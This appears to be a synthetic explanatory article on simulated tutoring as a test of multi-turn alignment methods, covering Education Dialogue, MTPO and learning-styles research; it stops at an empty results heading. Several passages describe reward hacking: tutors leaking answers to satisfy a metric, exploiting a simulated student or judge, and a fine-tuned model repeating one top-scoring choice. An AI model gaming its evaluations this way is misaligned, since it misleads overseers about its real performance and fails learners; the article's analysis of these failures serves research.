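# Simulated tutoring as a test of dialogue agents with long-term goals

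## Tutoring as a test of alignment over many turns

Alignment means making an AI system behave as the people who build and use it intend. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of this work comes after the model has learned to predict text. Developers collect judgements of its answers and train it to give answers that people prefer. Simulated tutoring is a way to compare alignment methods on a task where the whole conversation has to go well. One language model plays a teacher and another plays a student. When the lesson ends, the experimenters score the result, for instance by giving the student a problem to solve.

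Tutoring suits this test because a tutor's best moves often look unhelpful at the time. A tutor has to give enough help to keep the student from struggling, but not so much that the tutor does the student's work. In 2007 the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this the assistance dilemma. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, argue that language models resolve it by giving the answer. They partly blame training that rewards immediate helpfulness, because it penalizes a model for holding information back or asking a question that helps only several turns later.

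### Judging one reply at a time

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings to give any reply a score reflecting the contractors' preferences, then used the scores to train the language model further. Each episode ended after the language model received a prompt, wrote one reply and got its score. The paper calls this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where each pull pays out at once and doesn't affect the next.

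Single-turn preference training has good practical advantages. Replies to one prompt are easy to compare, nobody has to wait for a user to respond, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Developers can also apply the method to dialogue by treating the conversation so far as the prompt. But according to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), most preference training treats every task as single-turn, which is why models plan poorly in long conversations.

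Turn-level feedback is a score or preference for a single reply, and conversation-level feedback is a score or preference for a whole conversation after it ends. Turn-level feedback alone is not enough because, as *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) points out, good replies do not always add up to a good conversation. For example, a model helping with an article may write a good introduction and a good conclusion that do not fit together.

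In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) show that an average of separate scores can improve while the plans get worse. They built a metric that scores each choice in a plan of five learning activities independently against the learner's situation, then averages the scores. They then fine-tuned a model to correct the plans that scored worst. For those cases, the metric rose from +0.05 to +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1, while ratings from 31 trained educators, who judged the plans blind, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The average is highest when a plan repeats the single highest-scoring choice five times, and the fine-tuned model did this in every case. These were written plans with no student to reply, so the result is stronger evidence about the scoring method than about live tutoring.

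*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) comes closer to dialogue. It tested models on ambiguous queries and let them ask users what they meant before answering. The models were scored by F1, which reflects the overlap between their answers and those the users wanted. With Llama 3 as the base model, imitation training alone scored 31.5. Further training scored 30.9 when an existing single-turn reward model ranked the candidate questions, and 36.5 when the ranking depended on whether the user's reply led to the right answer. Some of that gap may come from the data, since the existing reward model had learned from general chatbot preferences, and simulated users supplied all the replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi also suspect that human raters favour complete but presumptuous answers over clarifying questions, which is plausible,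 though they did not test it on people.

### The conversation as a decision process

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe a conversation in the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Applied to a lesson, the terms are these:

- The context is what the lesson starts from, such as a topic or a maths problem.
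- The state is the dialogue so far.
- The action is the tutor's next utterance, and the policy is the tutor's rule for choosing it.
- The transition is the step to the next state: the student replies, and both utterances join the dialogue.
- The horizon, H, is the number of turns the tutor gets.
- The outcome is a score for the finished conversation or, where nobody can supply a number, a preference between two finished conversations that began from the same context.

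If each conversation gets a numerical score, the best policy is the one whose conversations score highest on average. Single-turn training is the special case in which each conversation has one turn (H = 1).

In simulated tutoring, the student is part of the environment, which means everything that the tutor interacts with and that determines its score. Training changes the tutor but not the student, so the tutor can affect the student only through what it says. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), the student is a fixed language model that samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same hint may lead to a correct step in one run and a new mistake in the next. The tutor cannot control which reply it gets, so it has to choose utterances that do well on average across the possible replies.

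Much of what matters is also hidden from the tutor. Macina and colleagues include the student's prior knowledge and misconceptions in the state, and the tutor has to infer these from what the student says. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a user's unstated goal. Such a problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. An utterance can therefore be useful for what it reveals about the student or user, even if it teaches nothing.

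### An invented example

Suppose that half of all students learn best from a diagram and half from a worked calculation, and that the tutor cannot tell which kind it faces. A fitting explanation succeeds with probability 0.8 and an unfitting one with probability 0.3. There is time for one explanation. (All these numbers are invented.)

A tutor that explains immediately will choose the kind of explanation the student prefers half the time, so it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If the tutor first asks which kind the student prefers, gets a truthful answer and acts on it, it succeeds with probability 0.8.

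A rater might instead see only the first turn of each lesson, which is a clear explanation in one and a question in the other. If the rater judges each turn by the chance that the student understands the topic right after it, the explanation scores 0.55 and the question scores 0, because no teaching has happened yet. These scores are correct, since explaining is the better policy over a single turn. But a reward model trained on such labels will give questions lower scores, and training will push the tutor towards a policy that leaves 45 students in 100 without an understanding of the topic, when a better policy would leave only 20.

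Raters could be told to judge each reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation, but they would then have to guess what the student will say and how the tutor will use it. A tutor that asks a question and ignores the answer succeeds with probability 0.55, the same as if it had not asked, and uses an extra turn. More generally, if the tutor gives the fitting explanation with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.5q, so asking helps only if q is above one half. The value of the question therefore depends on the rest of the tutor's policy, which keeps changing during training. Lang and colleagues similarly argue that, without seeing how the conversation unfolds, a rater can hardly tell whether a chatbot should answer a vague query or ask for details.

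Feedback on whole conversations ranks the two policies correctly on average, but individual labels are noisy. If a rater compares one finished lesson from each policy and prefers the one in which the student understood, the asking tutor wins with probability 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and loses with probability 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. The other 0.53 are ties. If the rater breaks ties at random, a single label favours the better policy only 62.5% of the time. The label also doesn't show which turn made the difference, a difficulty known as credit assignment. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a persistent trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easier to train on but also easier to game, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but are noisy and depend on the simulator.

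Scoring whole conversations also misses what happens after they end. In the study by Macina and colleagues, each lesson covers one problem. Over training, the share of the tutor's moves that assigned the student independent work fell to 0.0%. The researchers attribute this to the benefits of withdrawing support, which appear over several problems and so never appear before the test in a one-problem lesson.

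### Four training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies by raising the probability it gives to each word of the example. For a tutor, the examples are turns from human or synthetic lessons. SFT is usually the first stage, and the other methods start from the model it produces. SFT does not measure whether a lesson worked. Adak and colleagues conclude that it teaches a model the form of tutoring but not how to weigh competing educational goals.

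Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a judgement of quality. People compare pairs of outputs (in tutoring experiments an AI judge often does it for them), and a reward model r learns to fit their choices through the rule

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly PPO (proximal policy optimization), then moves the policy towards outputs with high scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model limits the damage where the reward model is wrong. The output need not be a single reply. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on whole conversations in a simulated classroom, Education Dialogue. They also devised an algorithm, MTPO, that uses a preference model instead, which estimates directly how likely a judge is to prefer one conversation to another.

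Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the best policy under a given reward has an exact formula, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. The implied reward of an output y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that cancels when comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Here π is the policy being trained, π_ref is a fixed reference copy and β is a constant. Training widens the gap in implied reward between the preferred and rejected outputs, using what the original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), calls "a simple cross-entropy loss".

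*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) applies DPO to individual tutor turns. It gathers several candidate replies at each turn from human tutors and language models. It scores each reply by whether a student model predicts a correct answer next and by how well the reply follows teaching principles, then trains on pairs of good and poor replies. This scoring looks only one student turn ahead. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, describes versions of DPO that compare whole dialogues. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also worry that DPO normally uses a fixed set of conversations, so the tutor is trained on dialogues that an older version of itself produced.

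Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs only a numerical score for each conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues have the current tutor hold eight complete dialogues with the student on the same maths problem and give each dialogue one reward at the end. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If five dialogues earned 1 and three earned 0, the successes would get about +0.77 and the failures about −1.29. Training makes the tutor's words more likely in the first group and less likely in the second, and does not train on the student's words. Because dialogues are compared only with others on the same problem, a hard problem does not count against the tutor. But every tutor utterance in a dialogue receives the same credit, including a poor hint in a successful lesson. Wang and colleagues try to fix this by training a second model to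 divide the final reward among the turns.

### What an environment has to specify

To run any of these methods on whole lessons, researchers must decide where the tasks come from, who plays the student, when the lesson stops, what counts as success, and who or what judges it. Two recent environments, both with a maths tutor, make these choices quite differently.

| Part | Macina and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
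|---|---|---|
| Task source | 8,671 pairs of similar maths problems, one for the lesson and one for the test | 500 maths problems |
| Student | A fixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes its own mistakes | A Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that knows the full problem and reveals it in parts |
| Stopping rule | The tutor ends the lesson, or 22 turns pass | The conversation ends after K turns |
| Measure of success | The student's gain on the unseen problem, with the tutor's words hidden | Whether the answer is correct |
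| Judge | A language model checks that the tutor said nothing false and did not hand over the solution | A language model checks the answer |

Wang and colleagues call their task maths tutoring, but it does not include a test of the student. A model can meet all the scoring requirements by drawing out the full problem and then solving it. The other environment penalises this behaviour as answer leakage, where the tutor gives the student the solution instead of helping the student find it. Results from the two environments are therefore hardly comparable, whichever training method produced them.

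*Sherpa* (2026) also rewards the change in the student's success, but it gives each student an archetype, so the tutor has different kinds of learner to adapt to. In *Learning to Prompt* (2026), a high-school tutoring session runs for 1 to 15 turns depending on how motivated the simulated student is. The tutor can therefore lose a bored student early, a risk it would not face if it decided when to stop.

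### Why researchers simulate students

The first reason to simulate students is that it saves time and money. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues train on 10,000 problems with eight dialogues each, so one pass takes 80,000 conversations. *StudentSim* (Zhai and Gao, 2026) describes evidence about which guidance works for which student as sparse, and as slow and expensive to collect from real students. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that some developers ask experts to play the student instead of a language model, but this is also slow and expensive.

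Repeatability is arguably the deeper reason for simulating pupils. GRPO compares several lessons that start from the same point, and a real pupil cannot take the same lesson eight times without remembering the first. A simulated pupil can, so researchers can try different tutor moves on the same state of knowledge and see what follows from each. A tutor in training also teaches badly much of the time, and the high-school system's simulator was built partly to spare real pupils from this.

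Simulated students are used both to train tutors and to evaluate them, and a student that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for the other. An unrealistic student makes evaluation scores less accurate. When a tutor is trained on one, it can learn shortcuts that work only on that student, as Adak and colleagues warn. If the same student is then used to test the tutor, those shortcuts raise its score. Testing with real people is the natural safeguard, and the results can be good. Wu and colleagues trained a writing assistant against simulated users, then tested it with 201 crowd workers, whose satisfaction rose by 17.6% while the time they spent fell by 10.4%. Such tests are rarer in tutoring. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 14 used simulated students and 10 measured learning in real ones.

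Macina and colleagues train tutors on one measure but rank them on separate benchmarks with other students and other judges, and they give a good reason for this. On the training measure, where 1 would mean that the lesson closed the student's whole gap, every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29. Two weaker tutors that gave the answer in 83% and 93% of dialogues still scored 0.13 and 0.14, which suggests that much of the gain came from the student's own attempts. Macina and colleagues therefore treat this score only as evidence that training improved what it was meant to improve.

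## Education Dialogue: how the simulated classroom is built

Lang and colleagues built Education Dialogue to compare training methods on a task where nobody can give a conversation a numerical score. A teacher model has to teach a student model a school topic, and a judge model decides which of two finished lessons is better. The teacher can learn only from these preferences, whereas in their other environment, a simulated car dealership, the reward is the sale price of the car. They built the classroom by following the stages of RLHF, with prompted language models in place of people.

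### Writing the lessons

Gemini Ultra, a large Google language model, generates the lessons. Each lesson starts from one of 78 topics, such as photosynthesis, irony, Joan of Arc and the Eiffel Tower. The student and the teacher also each get two randomly chosen traits.

| Trait | Possible values |
|---|---|
| How the student likes to learn | Discussion and questions; lectures; hands-on activities; stories, games and creative work |
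| What the student does otherwise | Gets rude; gets disengaged; gets frustrated; gets anxious; might adapt; might tell the teacher |
| How the teacher likes to teach | Lectures; discussion and inquiry; hands-on activities; formative assessment (checking understanding along the way) |
| What the teacher does otherwise | Gets frustrated; blames the student; gives up; might adapt to the student; might insist |

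Gemini Ultra then writes the whole lesson in one go, playing both teacher and student. Lang and colleagues chose this method because it makes the two characters more consistent with each other. Their prompt specifies roughly 10 to 15 turns and lets either side end the lesson with a closing marker. According to the prompt, the teacher does not know beforehand how the student likes to learn, and there is only a "small chance" that the teaching succeeds. Gemini Ultra also has to estimate the probability that the student understood the material.

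These lists allow 16 pairings of a student's preference with a teacher's, and only three of them match. Some students want stories and games, but no teacher prefers to teach that way. If the pairings are drawn evenly, the teacher's favourite method is wrong for the student in 13 out of 16 lessons, and four of the six possible student reactions to that are unpleasant. A teacher who wants the lesson to go well therefore usually has to switch methods.

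The small chance of success is presumably meant to stop Gemini Ultra from making every lesson succeed, but it may not have had much effect. In five of the paper's seven sample conversations, the student ends up claiming at least some understanding, though seven hand-picked samples cannot establish a rate.

Google Research's public *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 lessons for training and 7,234 for testing, or about 600 per topic. Each entry includes the topic, the four traits and the conversation, with each turn labelled by speaker. The listed fields do not include the estimated probability of understanding, although the published prompt includes a request for it. The files also omit the judge's preferences and the trained student model, so anyone who wants to rebuild the classroom has to train a student and find a judge. Two groups that do this will have different environments,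 even if both report using Education Dialogue. Google Research archived the repository on 1 January 2026, making it read-only.

### Turning the lessons into a classroom

A written lesson cannot respond to a new tutor, so Lang and colleagues fine-tune two smaller models on the lessons, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Both belong to T5, an older family of Google language models, and have either 770 million or 3 billion parameters. The training technique is "teacher forcing", in which the model predicts each word of the original lesson from the original words before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions.

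The teacher model receives the topic, and a separate student model receives the description of how the student likes to learn, so the teacher model has to infer the preference from the conversation. Gemini Ultra had access to the preference when it wrote the teacher's lines, so it could only imitate a teacher who didn't know it.

Next, the two models hold new lessons, and Gemini Ultra chooses the better lesson in each pair. Lang and colleagues use these choices to train a reward model, which scores a single lesson, and a preference model, which compares two.

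The reward model and the preference model can differ when the judge's preferences are circular, for example when it prefers lesson A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce that pattern, but a preference model can, because it doesn't have to place the lessons on a single scale. In the Education Dialogue experiments, tutors that learned from the preference model did better than those that learned from the reward model.

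Lang and colleagues also need feedback on single turns for comparison. They show the judge an unfinished lesson with two possible replies by the teacher, and ask which reply will lead to a better interaction. They use the same description of a good interaction, but the judge now has to predict how the rest of the lesson would go.

### Two lessons on the periodic table

Two of the sample conversations show the kind of difference the judge is supposed to notice. In both, the student likes discussion and gets anxious without it, while the teacher prefers to lecture.

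In the worse lesson, the student is unsure about the topic and asks whether the class could discuss it. The teacher refuses, explains that the table is an arrangement of the elements, and calls class discussions a waste of time. When the student admits feeling overwhelmed, the teacher blames them for not paying attention. The student asks twice more for a different approach, but the teacher refuses to change a whole teaching style for one student, and the student ends the lesson.

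The better lesson also begins badly, with the teacher announcing an explanation followed by a quiz. The student finds this boring and would rather ask questions. This time the teacher admits to preferring lectures but agrees to try a discussion. The student asks how to tell which element has a given number of protons. The teacher's answer is somewhat garbled, but the student thanks the teacher for explaining it clearly. When the teacher then proposes moving on to the quiz, the student ends the conversation.

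The second teacher is clearly better than the first, so a method that moves a model towards the second teacher's behaviour is useful. But the only evidence that the second student learned anything is that the student says so, because the quiz that might have confirmed it never takes place.

### What the judge rewards

The judge's instructions describe a good lesson by qualities "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic". The teacher should explain things clearly, show enthusiasm and invite questions and participation. Students should feel free to ask for clarification, offer their own ideas and respectfully disagree. The instructions do not forbid the judge from considering understanding, but every listed quality concerns how the lesson is conducted, so a lesson can win the comparison even if the student learned nothing.

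It can also win while teaching something false. In another sample, on the First World War, the teacher names Russia as one of the Allies, then moments later lists the Central Powers as Germany, Austria-Hungary and "Ottoman Russia". Neither character notices. The teacher is patient, slows down on request and invites the student to summarize, and the student finishes by claiming to understand. A judge that followed its instructions closely would find much to like in this conversation. The instructions don't include checking facts, though a capable judge might mark the teacher down for being unclear.

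The student's own verdict doesn't fill the gap. The University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research*, a guide for university teachers, warns that satisfaction with a class and students' recollections of their success are subjective measures and generally inaccurate. Real students at least have some knowledge to misjudge. The simulated student's profile contains a preference and a temper, but not what the student knows at the start or gets wrong. The student can therefore say that it all makes sense now without any change in its knowledge.

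For the same reason, adding a quiz would not be enough. A T5 model may already be able to answer from its training that Russia fought on the Allied side, so a correct answer after the lesson would not show that the student learned this from the lesson. A meaningful test would need a student with specified gaps in its knowledge, or at least a measure of how much the student improves, like the one Macina and colleagues use.

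Because Gemini Ultra supplies the preferences, Lang and colleagues state that the aim within this environment is to agree with Gemini Ultra, not with a human rater, and they treat human evaluation as only a proxy for that aim. This is reasonable for testing whether an algorithm can learn a given set of preferences. But the same model generated the original lessons and determines what counts as a good one, so a tutor's success is little evidence that teachers would approve of it.

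### Keeping the student in character

The preference works as a hidden goal only if the student keeps it for the whole lesson. Language models often fail at this. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) prompted models to play a patient, a student or a chat partner with a given character. The models frequently acted out of character, even with a reminder of the role at each step of the conversation.

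Abdulhai and colleagues measure consistency by having a judge model check whether each line fits the character description, whether it contradicts any earlier line, and whether the conversation so far still implies the right answers to questions about the character. They then reverse the usual setup by training the simulated person and holding the other speaker fixed, with consistency as the reward. This training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

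The Education Dialogue student may drift less than a student who relies on a prompt alone, because it learned from lessons in which one author controlled both characters. Still, in three of the five conversations in the paper's appendix, the student thanks the teacher and then adds "You're welcome" in the same turn. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) reuses the classroom to train tutors to personalize their teaching. In one of its sample lessons, a student first asks for stories and games but, after the teacher proposes experiments, claims to learn best by doing things. A tutor that steers the student towards the tutor's own favourite method in this way may appear to have adapted to the student.

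According to the University of Michigan guide, however, people's learning preferences may depend on the topic and change over time. A simulated student whose preferences stay fixed would be easier to train against but perhaps less realistic.

### Do real students learn better when taught their way?

The traits in Education Dialogue resemble "learning styles", the idea that people differ in which way of teaching works best for them. The most common version is that teaching should match the learner's preference, so a "visual learner" gets pictures and a "verbal learner" gets text. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) reviewed the evidence in *Learning Styles*. They found ample evidence that people have preferences about how to study, but explained that this does not establish that people learn more when teaching takes those preferences into account.

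Pashler and colleagues argue that an experiment testing the second claim must sort students by style, randomly assign the students in each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. To support the claim, the results must show that the method that works best for one group differs from the one that works best for another, a pattern they call a crossover interaction. Without it, a school could give everyone the better method and ignore styles.

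An experiment included in Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's later review shows why the crossover matters. Students read 20 statements and either pictured them or thought about how they sounded. Both those labelled visual learners and those labelled auditory learners remembered far more when they pictured the statements. Picturing was the better method for both groups, but the visual learners' results alone would have looked like strong support for matching.

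Pashler and colleagues found virtually no evidence of the required pattern. The single study that might have qualified tested 324 gifted pupils, drew its result from about a third of them, and excluded outliers for unspecified reasons. Several sound experiments found evidence against the pattern. In one, students taking a computer lesson on electronics got extra help in words or in diagrams. They did no better with the kind they preferred, no matter which of nearly 20 measures the researchers used to sort them. Pashler and colleagues added that many versions of the idea had not been tested.

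More recent evidence is slightly more favorable to matching instruction to learning styles. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found an average benefit from matching of 0.31 standard deviations. However, only 11 of the 42 learning measures showed a crossover, and only five studies met the reviewers' quality standards. Every study lasted a single session, and the results varied widely for reasons the reviewers could not identify. They conclude that the benefits are too small and infrequent to justify widespread use. A broader review, whose abstract appears in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), draws on 17 meta-analyses and reports an effect of only 0.04 for studies that test matching.

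Expectations may explain part of the benefit. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment in which researchers gave students false results from a learning-styles test. The students scored higher when the material matched the style they had been told they had, and their actual test results made no difference. But the Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews evidence for schools, warns that telling pupils what kind of learner they are is likely to undermine their belief that they can succeed through effort.

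This research fits Education Dialogue only loosely. Most of the experiments compare pictures, text and sound, while the simulated students choose between lectures, discussion, practical work and stories. According to the prompt, students may become rude, bored, frustrated or anxious when they don't get their way, but it doesn't state outright that they learn more when they do. Real students also have preferences, and some react badly when these are ignored. The simulation is more doubtful when a student who dislikes the method declares that learning is impossible, or one who likes it quickly claims to understand. This pattern doesn't always hold. In a sample on foreshadowing, the teacher refuses to use games or stories and gives an example from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the student begins to follow.

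The more serious problem may be that the Education Dialogue student has no specified prior knowledge, so a tutor cannot learn from the simulation to adjust to what a student already knows. Pashler and colleagues accept that the best method often differs from one student to another, and they stress differences in prior knowledge because new learning builds on old.

### Adapting to a hidden preference

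Education Dialogue exists to compare training algorithms. For that purpose, it needs a student with some trait that the tutor cannot see at first and that affects the conversation. The trait doesn't have to be realistic, and the environment doesn't need a true theory of learning. If one algorithm produces tutors that discover and respond to the trait and another does not, researchers have learned something about the algorithms. Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave more realistic environments to later research.

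The reply is right about what such a benchmark needs, but Education Dialogue may not test adaptation very strictly, partly because the student's preference is often hardly hidden. In five of the seven printed conversations, the student volunteers it or gives a strong hint, for example by asking for something more hands-on. The tutor in such a lesson only needs to listen and go along with the student, without probing for the preference.

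The judge's instructions are a bigger problem because they include the two conversations and a general description of good teaching, but not what either student wanted. The description also favors questions and active participation, which is close to one of the four student preferences and far from another. A student who likes lectures might be happiest with a clear, uninterrupted explanation, but the instructions give the judge reasons to mark that lesson down. A tutor could therefore score well by learning to meet the judge's criteria and holding a lively discussion with every student, regardless of the student's preference.

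Researchers could check this with the public data, which record each student's preference. For students who like lectures, they could pair a good lecture with a good discussion on the same topic and see which the judge chooses. If the judge usually prefers the discussion, the score measures a style of teaching more than adaptation.

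## Comparing alignment methods on Education Dialogue

Lang and colleagues tested whether a tutor runs lessons better when trained on judgements of whole lessons rather than single replies. They trained eight versions of the Education Dialogue teacher and had judge models compare the resulting lessons. The versions differ in what the judge compared during training and in how the tutor learned from the judge's choices.

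### The competing methods

| Method | What the judge compares | What the tutor learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nothing | The teacher's lines in the lessons that Gemini Ultra wrote |
| Single-turn, predicted | Two replies at the same point in a lesson, by their likely effect on the rest of it | A reward model (RLHF) or a preference model (Nash-MD) |
| Single-turn, played out | Two replies at the same point in a lesson, by the finished lessons they led to | A reward model (RLHF) or a preference model (Nash-MD) |
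| Multi-turn RLHF | Two finished lessons on the same topic | A reward model that scores one finished lesson |
| MTPO | Two finished lessons on the same topic | A preference model that compares the tutor's own lessons |
| MTPO-τ | Two finished lessons on the same topic | A preference model that compares lessons by a blend of the tutor and a reference model |

Lang and colleagues describe the predicted labels as the usual way to get human ratings of long conversations. For the played-out labels, the simulated lesson continues to the end from each of the two replies. The judge then compares the finished lessons under its normal instructions, and the label favors the reply that led to the better lesson. This takes much more computation, but each label is based on how the lessons turned out rather than on the judge's guess.

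Lang and colleagues trained two tutors on each kind of turn-level label, one with RLHF and one with Nash-MD. Nash-MD, an earlier algorithm by Rémi Munos and colleagues, learns from a preference model and treats each reply as a separate task. MTPO extends Nash-MD to whole conversations.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Multi-turn RLHF relies on scores, so it cannot represent circular preferences. These can arise even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three raters order three teaching styles as follows:

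- Rater 1: discussion, lectures, practical work
- Rater 2: lectures, practical work, discussion
- Rater 3: practical work, discussion, lectures

A randomly chosen rater prefers discussion to lectures, lectures to practical work, and practical work to discussion, each with probability 2/3. Wu, Viano and colleagues (*Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, 2025) say such cycles usually arise when researchers average the preferences of a population.

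If the training data compare each pair of styles equally often, the best-fitting reward model gives all three styles the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance of winning for each style in every comparison, so a tutor that always lectures gets no signal that discussion would beat lecturing two times in three. If the data contain many more comparisons of discussion with lectures than of the other pairs, discussion gets the highest score. A tutor trained on this score will move towards always holding discussions, although practical work beats discussion two times in three.

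A preference model can represent the circle, and under it the best tutor picks each style a third of the time. This tutor wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 against a tutor that always holds discussions. The same is true against the other two styles, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time.

This problem doesn't arise when success is already measured as a number. In the maths environment of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, a program can check the student's answers, so the tutor can train directly on the scores.

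### How MTPO works

MTPO stands for multi-turn preference optimization. It looks for the policy

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that the judge prefers a finished lesson by π to a finished lesson by π′ on the same topic. For each candidate policy π, the formula finds the opponent π′ that does best against it, then picks the candidate that does best against its toughest opponent. Every policy scores exactly one half against itself, so no candidate can guarantee more than one half. The solution guarantees one half, which means that no other policy beats it more often than it loses. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, since two players who both use π* have nothing to gain from switching.

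Lang and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy μ, such as the SFT model. The penalty is a constant α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The penalty for a whole lesson is the sum of the penalties at each turn, because both policies face the same student and the student's contribution cancels. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

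The objective is about whole lessons, but the tutor has to choose one utterance at a time. A Q-function connects the two. In reinforcement learning, it gives the expected result of taking some action now and following the policy afterwards. In MTPO, the result is a preference:

Q(x, y) = E[P(finished lesson ≻ π′) − α × (KL penalties from this turn on)].

Here x is the lesson so far and y is a possible next utterance. The tutor says y and finishes the lesson with its usual policy π. The judge then compares this lesson with one that the opponent π′ taught from the beginning.

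The opponent starts over instead of continuing from x, which is an important difference from the single-turn methods. Suppose a safe hint always leads to an adequate lesson, while a risky hint leads to an excellent lesson 45% of the time and a poor one otherwise. In a direct comparison, the safe hint wins 55% of the time. But if the opponent's lessons are always good (better than adequate but worse than excellent), the safe hint never wins and the risky hint wins 45% of the time. The risky hint therefore has the higher Q-value, even though feedback that compares the two hints with each other favours the safe one.

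In training, the opponent is the tutor itself. This is called self-play. After t updates, the tutor has policy π_t, and the Q-values measure how its possible utterances would do against lessons by π_t. As the tutor improves, its opponent improves too. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π_t(y | x)^(1−αη) · exp(η Q(x, y)),

where η is the step size and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. The first factor pulls the tutor back towards the reference policy, the second keeps it near its current behaviour, and the third makes utterances with high Q-values more likely.

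For example, suppose the tutor can either ask a question or lecture. Both μ and π_t give each option a probability of 0.5, η is 1, and the Q-values are 0.8 for the question and 0.4 for the lecture. The first two factors multiply to 0.5 for each option, whatever α is. The weights are 0.5 × e^0.8 ≈ 1.113 for the question and 0.5 × e^0.4 ≈ 0.746 for the lecture. Dividing each by their sum, 1.859, gives new probabilities of about 0.60 for the question and 0.40 for the lecture.

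If the Q-values stayed the same, further updates would keep favouring the question, but the pull towards μ would stop its probability from reaching 1. With α = 0.1, the probability would be 0.68 after the second update and settle at 0.98. With α = 0.4, it would settle at 0.73. In real training, the Q-values change because each update alters both the rest of the tutor's lesson and the opponent.

MTPO-τ uses almost the same update, except that a blend of π_t and μ plays both sides when the algorithm computes the Q-values. Lang and colleagues suspect that this helps because a well-trained tutor says nearly the same thing every time, so comparing two of its lessons on a topic teaches it little. The blend produces more varied lessons. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

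Multi-turn RLHF uses the same update as MTPO, but with the reward model's score in place of the preference. The experiment can therefore separate two effects fairly well. Comparing multi-turn with single-turn RLHF shows what feedback on whole lessons adds, and comparing MTPO with multi-turn RLHF shows what preferences and self-play add.

### What the convergence proof covers

Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium. If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(α(t + 2)), then at every iteration t

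KL(π* ‖ π_t) ≤ 32HB² / (α²(t + 1)),

where H is the number of turns and B is an upper limit on the size of the Q-values. Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. The result applies to the latest policy, so there is no need to average over all the policies so far.

The bound is too loose to show how close a real training run gets to the equilibrium. For a lesson of 10 turns, with α = 0.01 (one of the values Lang and colleagues tried) and an optimistic B = 1, the bound is still 64 after 50,000 updates, the length of their training runs. But another of their results implies that the untrained reference policy is already within 1/(2α) = 50 of the equilibrium.

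The proof also assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every utterance in every state separately, using exact Q-values. This is impossible for a language model, because there are far too many possible conversations. The version that Lang and colleagues actually trained differs from the proved one in four ways:

- The tutor is a T5 model that uses the same weights in every state, so an update meant for one situation also changes the tutor's behaviour in others.
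- The Q-values are estimates. They rely on a second network that predicts the value of each state, and on a preference model trained beforehand on the judge's choices.
- The tutor takes small gradient steps instead of computing the new policy exactly.
- The training objective leaves out the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Lang and colleagues argue that the pull towards μ provides enough stability, though they believe the missing term would have helped.

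The case for using MTPO to train tutors therefore rests mostly on the experiments. Work by Wu and colleagues suggests that an algorithm that is faster in theory may not be faster at training language models. They devised two related algorithms, MPO and OMPO, and proved that OMPO needs far fewer updates. In small artificial worlds where they could compute everything exactly, OMPO got very close to equilibrium after 100 updates, while MPO needed 2,000. But when they used each algorithm to train a language model on conversations, the OMPO model scored 6.78 out of 10 after three rounds and the MPO model scored 6.73.

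### The results

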